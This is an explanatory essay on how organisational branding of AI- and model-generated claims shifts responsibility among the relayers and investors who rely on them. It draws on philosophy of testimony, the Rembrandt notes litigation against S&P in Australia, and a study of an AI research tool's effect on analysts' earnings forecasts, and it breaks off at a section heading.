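# How an organisation's name on AI-generated claims shifts responsibility among the people who pass them on

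## How a model's claim reaches readers under an organisation's name

Banks, consultancies, law firms, newspapers and police forces all publish statements that a computer model helped to produce. Some models are statistical programs that compute a credit rating or a forecast, and others are language models, which generate text. Readers, and the advisers, journalists, analysts and lawyers who pass the statements on, mostly see the organisation's name and not the model behind it. When a statement is false, people ask who should have caught the error and who should pay for the damage. The organisation's name makes both questions harder to answer because it gives everyone who receives the statement a reason not to check it.

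In an invented example, an analyst at a bank asks a language model to draft a research note on a company that runs care homes. The draft gives the company's debt as twice its yearly earnings, but in the company's accounts it is four times. The analyst does not notice the error, and the bank publishes the note. A financial adviser repeats the figure in a letter to a client. The client buys the company's bonds because of this figure and loses £10,000 when the company fails.

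The debt figure is a *model-generated claim*, meaning any statement of fact, forecast or rating that a computer model produced, wholly or partly. The bank is the *branding organisation* because the claim appears under its name. The adviser is a *relayer*, a person or body that passes the claim on, and the client is the *relying party*, who acts on it and bears the loss if it is false. A real chain may have several relayers or none, and an adviser who prints the figure on the firm's own letterhead without mentioning the bank is also a branding organisation.

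The wrong figure may be a *hallucination*, which is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a source that does not exist. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and builds its answer from likely ones. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes training as aiming at a match with the data, not at truth. The model must produce some likely continuation even where the data are thin, so the result can be plausible but false. This explains why such errors happen, but not how often. A model that can look up the accounts or decline to answer should make fewer of them.

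Other errors are harder to spot because the numbers are real. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, deals with real numbers that come from a different experimental run than the one the text credits. The care-home figure might likewise be correct for an earlier year, and someone who searched the company's filings for it would find it and think the claim was confirmed. So *verification* has to mean checking a claim against its original source or evidence, including what the number refers to there. An adviser who checks only that they have quoted the bank's note correctly has not verified what it says about the debt.

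### Four meanings of "responsible"

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) spreads responsibility for AI output over developers, who decide what a model can produce, institutions that deploy it, and users who present poorly verified output as authoritative. That seems right as a list of who is involved. It leaves open what each of them is responsible *for*, and in which sense, and people who argue about a false claim often slide from one sense to another. Four are worth keeping apart:

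1. Having caused the error, or its spread. The model's draft, the analyst's oversight and the adviser's letter all qualify, because without any one of them the client would not have read the false figure in that letter.
2. Having had a *duty to check*, an obligation, professional or legal, to verify a claim before passing it on. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and an adviser can breach it with a figure that happens to be correct.
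3. Deserving blame. This is a moral judgement, and it depends on what the person knew, or should have known, and could have done.
4. Being liable, that is, having a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a sanction.

People and organisations are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. The bank may be liable for its analyst's mistake although nobody on its board did anything blameworthy. The adviser may deserve blame but owe nothing if the contract with the client excludes such claims. Only the causal sense fits the language model itself, since it isn't accountable to a profession and has no money to pay damages.

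### Why people rely on a name

The adviser may not have been lazy. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can gather the evidence for more than a small part of what they believe, and that a layman who insisted on trying would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts. Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

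On Hardwig's account, this is rational because the adviser, who has no evidence about the care-home company's debt, has evidence that the bank's analysts are competent and do their work. That gives the adviser good reason to believe that the analysts have good reason to believe the figure. Such chains can be long, but a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has evidence for the claim.

In the example it doesn't, because the analyst never opened the accounts. The adviser has the same reasons for trusting the bank as when analysts read the accounts themselves, and the note looks the same, but nobody at the bank has done the inquiry that this trust assumes.

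Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that Hardwig makes trust sound blinder than it needs to be, since a novice can often learn something about the source. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the descriptions. You lose that reason if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Lawyers would call the blindfold a *red flag*, a sign that should lead a reasonable person to doubt a source they may otherwise rely on. A bank's logo gives the adviser no such sign, because it looks the same whether or not the source of the claim was in a position to know.

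The bank might have tested the model on thousands of figures and found that it errs less often than analysts do. The bank's name would then still give readers some reason to trust a figure, but that reason would be the model's average error rate and no longer a qualified person's examination of that particular figure. Whether that is good enough depends on the tests, and someone who passes the figure on usually can't know whether the bank ran any.

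A person can also sign a claim without being prepared to defend it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for cases where AI shapes a claim or an evaluation and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. In one of Ye's cases, an academic reviewer submits objections written by a model and could not defend them if challenged, but remains formally responsible. A *provenance record* is information attached to a claim that shows who or what produced it, from which sources, and who checked it. Such a record would reveal the model's part in the review, but on Ye's argument it could not show whether the reviewer understood and endorsed the objections.

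Signs that material has been checked can also remain after the checking has lapsed. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course that gave students AI-generated study materials with a label identifying the person who had verified them. The students said they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, and that they trusted it because they knew the verifier from tutorials. The paper warns that the label could stay in place after the verification had become cursory, because generating material takes almost no effort while the time needed to verify it grows with volume. An analyst who used to write two notes a week and now signs off forty would be in much the same position.

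### When checking pays

Some arithmetic helps to show how much a name can change. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any of the works named here. Suppose a relayer checks a claim only when checking pays. Let q be the chance, as the relayer sees it, that the claim is false; d the chance that a check would find the error; L the loss if the error gets through; s the share of that loss that would fall on the relayer; and c the cost of the check. The relayer checks when

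q × d × s × L > c

The left side is the loss that the relayer expects to avoid by checking. If d is 0.8, s is 0.5, L is £10,000 and c is £100, an adviser who thinks that one such figure in ten is wrong (q = 0.10) expects to save £400 by checking, and so checks. If a trusted name lowers q to 0.01, the expected saving falls to £40, and the adviser does not check. The adviser stops checking once q falls below 0.025.

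If q really is 0.01, skipping the check is reasonable, because even somebody who bore the entire loss would be spending £100 to save an expected £80. It becomes a problem if the adviser's estimate dates from when analysts wrote the notes and the true rate is now 0.1. Each skipped check then saves the adviser £100 but costs the adviser and client together an expected £800.

The name can also lower s, the share of the loss an adviser expects to bear. An adviser who expects to blame the bank, and so to bear only a tenth of the loss, values the check at £80 even if they put q, the chance that the claim is wrong, at 0.10, and so skips it. Warning advisers about hallucinations raises q, but does little to persuade an adviser who skips the check because they expect somebody else to pay.

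The other quantities vary as well. An adviser who sends the same letter to 200 clients has 200 times as much at stake for the same £100, and so should check even a trusted figure. A journalist may reach far more people but bear almost none of their losses. Software can lower c for some claims. In *Beyond fabrication*, a cautious automatic checker could certify 23% of the claims in a held-out sample with over 90% precision, leaving people to review the rest. It certified only that a number traced back to the right run, so the number could still be wrong if the experiment was unsound.

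Now let the claim pass through n relayers, each of whom checks with chance v. If they act independently, an error gets past all of them with probability

(1 − v × d)^n

With three relayers and d at 0.8, an error has about a 5% chance of getting past all of them when v is 0.8 and a 78% chance when v is 0.1. It would take 37 careless relayers to filter out errors as well as three careful ones.

Assuming that the relayers act independently is optimistic, though. The bank's name lowers q for all of them at once, and the later ones can see that the earlier ones let the figure through. In the extreme case where either all three check or none does, the error survives 21% of the time at v = 0.8, instead of 5%, and 90% at v = 0.1. If their checks also succeed or fail together, perhaps because all three call the same outside expert, three relayers are no more likely to catch the error than one, and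 the survival rates rise to 36% and 92%.

The client, meanwhile, sees several respectable parties in agreement. Goldman works out what agreement of this kind is worth. Let H be the claim, X a source who believes it and Y a second person who believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

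If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If we treat "passes on" as "believes" and assume that relayers always pass on true claims, the arithmetic above gives a ratio for one relayer of 1 ÷ (1 − v × d), which is about 2.8 at v = 0.8 and 1.09 at v = 0.1. A client who starts with a 10% chance that the figure is false should lower it to about 0.5% after three careful and independent relayers, but only to 8% after three who seldom check. The client cannot tell from the adviser's letter which of these situations applies.

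### Where the blame goes

Three older ideas, none of them about language models, give different forecasts of what happens once the error comes out.

The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that people in that position are less likely to see their own share of responsibility, and that others are less likely to hold them to it. On this account, the developer, the analyst, the bank and the adviser will each regard the mistake in the care-home figure as mainly somebody else's.

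In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that someone else would have passed the claim on anyway, because if it clears one person it clears all the others. Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and a manager can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, so long as mistakes of that kind were probable. Describing the failure narrowly also helps to identify who is responsible. For example, "no one compared the debt figure with the accounts before publication" points to the people whose job was to check it, whereas "the client lost money" points to nobody in particular. Where the harm still exceeds what individuals can fairly answer for, Thompson would appoint named people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and correct it.

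In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for the behaviour of a machine that learns, because responsibility requires control. Ordinarily, a machine's manufacturer is responsible for defects and its operator for everything else, since the operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do. When the machine learns, neither of them can predict its behaviour. If the argument applies to the bank, the developer could not have foreseen the error, the analyst could not have controlled it, and nobody can justly be blamed for the loss.

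That argument only partly fits the chain, because much of it concerns machines that go on learning while in use, whereas a language model, as Bertina and Shakeri note, runs on weights already fixed by training. The model is still opaque, since nobody can tell from those weights what it will write. But the analyst only needed to compare the draft with the accounts before publication, which doesn't require predicting it. Matthias considers this remedy for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects it because the program is meant for places that have no expert to do the checking. A bank has analysts who can check, but it may be unwilling to spend the time the model saved on checking.

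In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) expects one person to take all the blame, and more than they deserve. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines cited human error. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In the care-home chain, the person most likely to take the blame is the adviser, whom the client has met, or perhaps the analyst. The comparison somewhat understates the adviser's responsibility, because the adviser could have checked the accounts more easily than the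 operators could have checked the water level.

Elish does not claim that the pattern is universal. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. On that reasoning, the adviser is most likely to be blamed if the false figure becomes a scandal immediately, and the bank if someone has time to trace the figure back to its draft first.

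## The AAA rating on the Rembrandt notes and the adviser that passed it on

Between November 2006 and June 2007, thirteen local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought Rembrandt notes, an investment that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given its highest grade, AAA. By the end of October 2008, the councils had lost more than 90% of the money they invested. They sued and won against S&P, ABN AMRO (the Dutch bank that designed the notes) and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS, the adviser that sold them). According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*, this was probably the first time a court had entered judgment against a rating agency for misleading conduct and negligence.

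The AAA rating was a model-generated claim, though no language model was involved. It rested on a computer simulation. S&P put its name to the rating, ABN AMRO and LGFS passed it on, and the councils relied on it. The chain is unusually easy to follow because the trial judge, Jayne Jagot, wrote 1,459 pages about it, according to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014).

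### A bet on the price of default insurance

A Rembrandt note was a *constant proportion debt obligation*, or CPDO, which one witness called "grotesquely complicated". A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The seller collects a regular premium, known as the spread, and pays out if the company defaults. The spread rises when investors think default is more likely. A CPDO buyer was in effect selling this insurance on the companies in two market indices, for up to fifteen times the money invested.

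A council that put in A$1 million was insuring A$15 million of debt and earned premiums on all of it. The contracts closed every six months, and if spreads had risen since the sale, the council took a loss because it had sold the insurance too cheaply. As a rough guide, when spreads rise by half a percentage point, the seller of a five-year contract loses a little over 2% of the sum insured, which at fifteen times leverage is about a third of the investment.

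The investor hoped that spreads would drift back towards their long-term average, as they tended to. After a rise, new contracts paid a higher premium, and if spreads then fell, the investor gained on those contracts too. The CPDO therefore raised its stakes after losses, up to the limit of fifteen times, to win the money back. ABN AMRO itself compared this to the casino strategy of doubling your bet when you lose. Either the CPDO would earn enough to stop betting and make all the promised payments, or the notes' value would fall below 10% of the original sum and they would "cash out", with nearly everything gone. A long rise in spreads with no recovery would make the notes cash out, and the financial crisis that began in 2007 brought such a rise.

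### How the notes got their AAA

S&P rated CPDOs by simulating how spreads and defaults might change over ten years, generally 100,000 times. To earn AAA, the notes had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of the runs. The simulated paths were random, but somebody had to choose the settings: where spreads started, what average they returned to and how fast, and how much they fluctuated (their volatility).

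ABN AMRO had a good idea of how S&P would rate the CPDO, partly because it employed two former S&P staff. The Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012) recounts that the bank worked out a set of inputs that produced AAA and pressed S&P to adopt them. S&P had assumed 35% volatility for another product on the same indices, and at that level the CPDO would not have received a AAA rating with the bank's other inputs. The bank told S&P in five written messages that actual volatility had averaged 15%, when the true figure was about 28%. S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the figure itself, although it could easily have done so. When its rating committee found the bank's assumption about long-run spreads too generous, it chose lower spreads but still used the false 15% volatility figure.

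Changing any one of the settings below, while leaving the others as S&P had them, was enough to lose the AAA rating.

| Setting | S&P's choice | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 15% | 25%, which S&P itself thought necessary by October 2006 | Not AAA |
| Starting spread | 0.36% | 0.294%, the market figure on the day of the rating | Not AAA |
| Initial period of low spreads (0.40%) | One year | Two years | Not AAA |
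| Assumed 7% benefit from rolling contracts over | Included | Left out | Below investment grade |

The results for volatility and the starting spread concern the notes the councils bought, and the other two concern the original version of the product. Low spreads are usually a sign of safe companies, but they made the notes riskier, partly because sellers of insurance earn less when premiums are low. Justice Jagot thought a flaw in the model might also explain this. The program generated defaults separately from spreads, so high spreads could bring in high premiums without the extra defaults that would go with them in reality.

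S&P ran no simulation for the issue that the councils bought. It treated the notes as a copy of an earlier issue and gave them the same grade, although its staff had already decided they could no longer use the 15% figure. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings called them "analytical bs at its worst".

S&P therefore also passed on information, first the bank's volatility figure and then its own old result. A council that checked whether S&P had awarded the AAA rating would have found that it had.

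### What LGFS sold and what the councils understood

LGFS took deposits from councils, and associations of councils owned it until 2004. By 2005, its profits had fallen sharply because rival firms were selling complicated debt products to its clients. It wanted a highly rated product of its own to sell, so it engaged ABN AMRO to structure the notes. It bought A$45 million of them, resold some to councils and kept about A$26 million worth.

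Justice Jagot found that the AAA rating and the involvement of LGFS were both decisive for every council. Only two of the thirteen had contracted LGFS for financial advice, but the others had dealt with it for many years and believed it would act in their interests. The council staff who made the investment decisions were not equipped to question the rating or LGFS. The appeal judges said that the witnesses "did not know what they did not know", as quoted in Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*.

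LGFS seems to have believed the rating as well. It put A$10 million belonging to another client, the insurer StateCover, into an earlier issue, in breach of an investment policy that LGFS had itself written, and it lost A$15.97 million on the notes it kept. With that much of its own money at stake, LGFS would have had good reason to check the rating if it had seriously doubted it and been able to test it. But The Monash Law e-Briefing (2014) explains that no investor could meaningfully test the rating, because investors had no access to the inputs and analysis behind it.

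### Liability for careless statements

S&P had no contract with the councils and did not know who they were. Courts are wary of awarding damages for purely financial loss in that situation, because other people can repeat a careless statement to almost anyone. The common-law rules on such claims, known as *negligent misstatement*, start from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. An advertising agency had asked, through its own bank, whether a client could pay its debts. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference, but the client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The Lords held that a person with special skill who gives information, knowing that somebody will rely on it, can owe that person a duty of care without any contract. The agency's claim still failed, because Heller had given its reference "without responsibility".

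*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited the duty. Caparo had bought shares in a company whose audited accounts overstated its profits, and it sued the auditors. The Lords rejected the claim because auditors report to help shareholders oversee the company, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. A duty arises when the speaker knows that the statement will reach a particular person or a member of an identifiable class in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that this person is likely to rely on it.

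Many US courts use section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, anyone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings can be liable to a limited group of people who justifiably rely on it. That group can include people the supplier has never dealt with, if the supplier knew that its client meant to pass the information on to them.

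By the time three appeal judges heard the Rembrandt case, S&P had accepted that the rating was flawed, and it argued mainly that it owed investors no duty. It published tens of thousands of opinions that almost anyone could read, and said it could not owe a duty to all of those readers. The judges answered that it owed a duty only to investors in the Rembrandt notes. S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so, as Clarke and Edwards point out, it could work out that there would be at most 80 such investors. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) stresses that the duty covered only S&P's opinion on credit risk, so S&P did not have to ask whether the notes suited a council.

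Australian courts also ask whether the claimant was *vulnerable*, meaning unable to protect itself from the other party's carelessness. S&P said that the councils and LGFS could have protected themselves. The judges disagreed because neither the councils nor LGFS could reproduce or second-guess the rating.

The court agreed that S&P's rating was an opinion, and neither a guarantee nor advice to buy, but this did not protect S&P. As De Bruyne (2016) explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, the court held that an expert who publishes an opinion also represents that there are reasonable grounds for it. S&P had no such grounds. Its complaint that the ruling would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees" seems overstated, because a forecast can turn out wrong without anyone having been careless.

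S&P's disclaimers stated that investors should not use ratings to make investment decisions. The court found this inconsistent with the reason anyone pays for a rating, which is that investors use them. A disclaimer could make clear that S&P was not recommending a purchase, but it could not remove the duty to take care over the rating without making the rating pointless. A disclaimer meant to exclude liability would also have to be far more prominent. Heller's disclaimer protected it from liability in *Hedley Byrne*, but Heller was a bank answering an enquiry free of charge, whereas S&P was paid to produce a rating for investors to rely on.

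Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would follow the decision. The judges repeated that investors could not second-guess the rating, but did not directly ask whether it was reasonable to rely on it alone. Clarke and Edwards argue that an investor who cannot assess the risk of default should pay an adviser who can, or buy something else. I think this objection has more force against LGFS, a financial firm that chose to commission the product, than against the councils, which had turned to LGFS for advice.

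### Why the rating did not protect LGFS

The court held LGFS liable to the councils even though it had reported the rating accurately. But the court treated LGFS as a victim on the notes that it kept, and ordered S&P and ABN AMRO to each pay half of its A$15.97 million loss, with no deduction for carelessness by LGFS.

The court found that the AAA rating did not clear LGFS of responsibility, because the rating covered only the risk of default and LGFS had misled the councils about other things. LGFS had not told them how far the value of the notes could swing before they matured. It had not properly explained that ABN AMRO had promised to buy the notes back only at whatever price they would fetch at the time. It also had no licence to deal in derivatives, which the notes legally were. The court also found that LGFS owed the councils a fiduciary duty of loyalty, and had breached it by failing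 to disclose that it needed such products to rescue its own business.

Someone who passes on a rating they cannot test may have an excuse for not verifying it, but that excuse does not cover what they add or leave out. LGFS's part was easy to separate from S&P's because S&P's was a grade with a published meaning. It would be harder to separate an adviser's part from an AI model's if the adviser worked the model's sentences into a letter without marking where they begin and end.

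### Dividing the loss

Justice Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia held S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS equally responsible for the councils' loss. The amounts she set out in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013) total A$15.86 million before interest, and range from A$466,612.92 for each of the councils that lost least to A$2,799,677.05 for Parkes.

Under *proportionate liability*, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of a loss. Bathurst council lost A$932,956.90, so S&P and ABN AMRO each owed it a third, or A$310,985.63. If S&P had been insolvent, Bathurst could not have recovered S&P's share from ABN AMRO. Under the traditional rule of *joint and several liability*, Bathurst could have collected the full sum from any one wrongdoer, which could then have sought contributions from the others.

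Australia extended proportionate liability to misleading conduct in finance in 2004. The High Court of Australia's *Selig v Wealthsure Pty Ltd* (2015) traces such laws to a perceived crisis over the cost of liability insurance. Claimants tended to sue only the insured professional, even when others had contributed to the loss. The reform helps that professional, but the claimant must now sue every wrongdoer to recover in full and bears the share of any who cannot pay.

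LGFS did not benefit from the scheme, because it does not cover breaches of fiduciary duty. The 2013 judgments therefore made LGFS liable to the councils for their entire loss, and S&P and ABN AMRO liable for a third each. LGFS sought an indemnity from the other two. In her reasons, Justice Jagot rejected this for the fiduciary claim. She wrote that LGFS could not have committed its breach without the conduct of S&P and ABN AMRO, but that their conduct did not cause the breach. Her formal orders nonetheless required each of them to reimburse LGFS for a third of what it paid the councils, which is hard to reconcile with that passage. LGFS's insurer had to cover its liability up to A$20 million.

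The councils cross-appealed to make S&P and ABN AMRO liable for the full amount as well, and succeeded. Section 1041H of the Corporations Act prohibits misleading conduct even when it is innocent, while section 1041E prohibits false statements by someone who knew or ought to have known that they were false, or did not care. The appeal judges held that a court could divide liability among defendants only under section 1041H. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that all three defendants had also breached section 1041E and the councils could choose to claim under it, so each became liable for the full amount. According to Hunt & Hunt's *Uncertainty Continues for the Proportionate Liability Regime in Australia* (2021), the judges reasoned that Parliament had not meant to protect deliberate or reckless wrongdoers. A differently composed bench had decided the opposite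 a week earlier, but the High Court adopted the Rembrandt judges' reading in *Selig*.

A firm that innocently passes on a misleading statement may owe only its share of the loss. If it ought to have known the statement was false, for instance because there were red flags, it can owe the whole loss.

### Ratings as protected opinion in the United States

In the US, rating agencies have a defence that S&P did not have in Australia. They argue that they are members of the financial press and that the First Amendment protects their ratings, "the world's shortest editorials", as free speech. If a court agrees and the rating is a matter of public concern, the claimant may have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Reusing ABN AMRO's 15% after deciding that it was wrong would plausibly meet that standard, but believing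 the figure without checking it might not.

De Bruyne describes how US courts have narrowed the defence. It is weak where an agency rates securities for a select group of investors rather than the public, helps to structure what it rates, or is paid only if the deal closes with the desired grade. In *In re Fitch*, an appeal court declined to treat the agency Fitch like a journalist because it had published a rating to meet a client's needs and had taken part in planning the transaction. In *CalPERS v Moody's*, brought by a Californian pension fund, the court held that the ratings were statements about the investments' present financial health, not mere predictions. On these tests, S&P would have struggled to defend the Rembrandt rating as journalism, since ABN AMRO had engaged it to rate notes for at most 80 buyers.

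Rulings of this kind let claims proceed but do not decide them. In 2014, Clarke and Edwards knew of no common-law court outside Australia that had held an agency liable to investors for pre-crisis ratings that underestimated risk. Banking Day reports that S&P responded to the Australian appeal by saying that investors must carry out their own due diligence.

### Rules that told investors to use ratings

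For decades, governments had given investors reasons to rely on ratings. In the 1930s, US bank supervisors began to bar banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote the ratings of "nationally recognised" agencies into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and similar rules followed for money-market funds. Investors subject to such rules need the rating whether or not they believe it. Private rules can have the same effect. When S&P cut the Rembrandt notes to BBB+ in February 2008, LGFS's investment policy no longer allowed it to hold them, and it sold them to its parent company for less than 40% of face value.

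Researchers were able to measure this effect separately from the information in the ratings because the SEC approved the Canadian agency DBRS's ratings for regulatory use in 2003, when investors could already see them. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that, after the approval, a DBRS grade one notch better than the other agencies' lowered a company's borrowing cost by about 0.39 percentage points. Investors learned nothing new about any company from the approval, so the most likely explanation is that the grade now counted under the rules.

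Other studies have asked whether investors relied on ratings alone. Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, examined mortgage-backed securities issued before the crisis. Buyers with their own information should have demanded higher yields on securities that later did badly. Buyers of lower-rated securities did, but among AAA securities the initial yield did not predict later performance. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found somewhat more scepticism. In the boom years, buyers demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers, including AAA ones, and those securities later lost more of their value. This suggests that some investors suspected agencies of favouring their biggest customers. Both studies infer what buyers knew from prices, so they cannot show who read the loan files, but Adelino's result is consistent with few buyers of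 AAA securities having done so.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators, for example, now ask whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay, and expect a bank to make its own assessment, which may take ratings into account. This removed a legal reason to rely on the grade but did not give small investors the means to rerun a simulation.

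The same Act tried unsuccessfully to make agencies liable as "experts" in offering documents, but it did make it easier to bring a fraud claim against them. An investor can now plead that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its method relied on, or to get them verified by a source independent of the issuer. S&P's use of the bank's volatility figure is close to a textbook example of this failure, though a claimant would still need to show that S&P acted knowingly or recklessly.

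The European Union has also discouraged financial firms from relying mechanically on ratings, and in 2013 it gave investors a right to sue rating agencies. De Bruyne explains that under article 35a of the EU regulation on these agencies, an investor must show that the agency broke one of the listed rules intentionally or with gross negligence, that this affected the rating, and that the investor reasonably relied on the rating. National law defines "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied". This claim is harder to win than the councils' claim in negligence, where ordinary carelessness was enough. Requiring reasonable reliance encourages investors to check ratings themselves. That makes sense for a pension fund with its own analysts, but it could leave an investor like Parkes council without compensation because it didn't make checks it was unable to make.

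### How far the comparison with language models goes

S&P acted much like the bank analyst in the care-home example when it accepted the 15% figure. Both could easily have looked at the evidence, but neither did.

The comparison is weaker for claims against the model's maker. A rating agency takes a fee to rate a particular product, regulators supervise it, and investors know whom to sue. The court could also examine S&P's method and establish that the notes would not have been rated AAA at 25% volatility, whereas a language model has no labelled setting for a company's debt that an expert could correct before running it again. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know who will rely on a given sentence or for what transaction, so a claim under *Caparo* would be difficult. A bank that sends the sentence to bond investors under its own name is much closer to S&P's position.

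The other big difference is that many language model errors are easy to check, which counts against people who pass them on. An adviser can compare a debt figure with the published accounts in a few minutes, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. The court accepted that LGFS and the councils could not have second-guessed the rating, and this was central to its finding that they were vulnerable. Someone who skipped an easy check would find it much harder to argue that they had no way to protect themselves.

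## Brokers' research written with AI tools

Most of the facts in a stockbroker's research note come from documents that anyone can read, unlike the simulation behind the Rembrandt rating. Analysts at brokers and investment banks write these notes, which typically analyse one listed company, forecast its earnings, set a target price for its shares and rate them "buy", "hold" or "sell". People in finance call this *sell-side research* because the analysts' employers sell securities and trading services to investors such as fund managers.

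Fund managers have traditionally paid banks for research through trading commissions. A bank may also profit when a company that likes its coverage hires it to sell new shares. When the SEC, the US markets regulator, adopted *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), a rule on analysts' honesty, it was worried that many investors did not know that banks could use favourable research to win such business, or that an analyst's pay might depend heavily on winning it.

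Financial advisers tell clients that a bank rates a share a "buy", and journalists report that the bank has raised its target price. Both tend to name the bank and leave out how the analyst reached that view. Data companies combine analysts' forecasts into a *consensus*, which the press uses to judge whether a company has beaten expectations. A reader of the consensus sees neither the bank nor the analyst. One analyst's mistake hardly moves an average of twenty forecasts, but the average would move more if ten analysts made the same mistake, which could well happen if they used the same AI tool.

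### More sources, less accurate forecasts

In December 2023 FactSet, a company that sells financial data to analysts, launched a language-model tool called Mercury. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English, and it uses FactSet's databases to answer them, draw charts and assemble presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used the launch to study how such a tool changes analysts' reports.

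They collected 162,862 reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024, and kept mainly those that revised an earnings forecast and came from teams active both before and after the launch. This left 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokers. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to count the sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two research assistants checked 198 passages and found that the model's error rate was about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods.

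The design is a *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in reports that cite FactSet with the change in reports that don't:

effect = (FactSet after − FactSet before) − (others after − others before)

FactSet reports had about 19 sources before the launch and 24 after it, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat. The estimated effect is therefore about five extra sources. Subtracting the change in other reports removes the effect of anything that influenced all analysts equally. Xue and colleagues also controlled for lasting differences between analysts, and for whatever happened to each company and each broker in a given year.

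They estimate that FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods. The number of sources for charts grew faster than the number for text or tables. The reports also became more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

The earnings forecasts, however, became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The measure is

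accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of all analysts' errors

where "all analysts" means those who covered the same company in the past 90 days. Suppose the median forecast was wrong by 10 cents a share and the standard deviation was 4 cents. An analyst who was wrong by 8 cents scores 0.5. After the launch, the score of FactSet reports fell by 0.157 relative to other reports, or about 0.6 cents a share in this example. The average score in the sample was 0.435, because new forecasts usually beat older ones, so the drop takes away about a third of a typical forecast's lead.

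Most of the loss occurred among overloaded analysts, meaning those who followed many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Analysts without these pressures lost little or nothing. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool increases the evidence analysts have to weigh but not the attention they can give it. The signs in FactSet reports about whether earnings would rise or fall also conflicted more after the launch, and reports with more conflict tended to have worse forecasts.

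Another possible explanation is that the added material was bad. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' financial data and recent consensus forecasts. They trained it on 70% of the sample, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The random forest was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average, and it did no worse on FactSet reports after the launch, even where the analysts were overloaded. So the information seems to have been as useful as before to a forecaster with no limit on attention. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weakened because the random forest could learn from later data than an analyst would have had.

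Xue and colleagues also found that the signals in the reports predicted changes in earnings about as well as before, which counts against widespread hallucination. But neither test would detect rare errors. One wrong debt figure in a hundred notes would barely affect an average, and both tests use only the direction of the evidence, up or down, which can be right even when the figure is wrong. They do not trace any particular false statement to Mercury.

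Accuracy also did not fall further in the reports published fastest, which they take as evidence that analysts were not skipping review to save time. But speed is a rough guide to whether analysts reviewed a report, since one who publishes two weeks after the announcement may also have checked nothing.

### Citing FactSet is not the same as using Mercury

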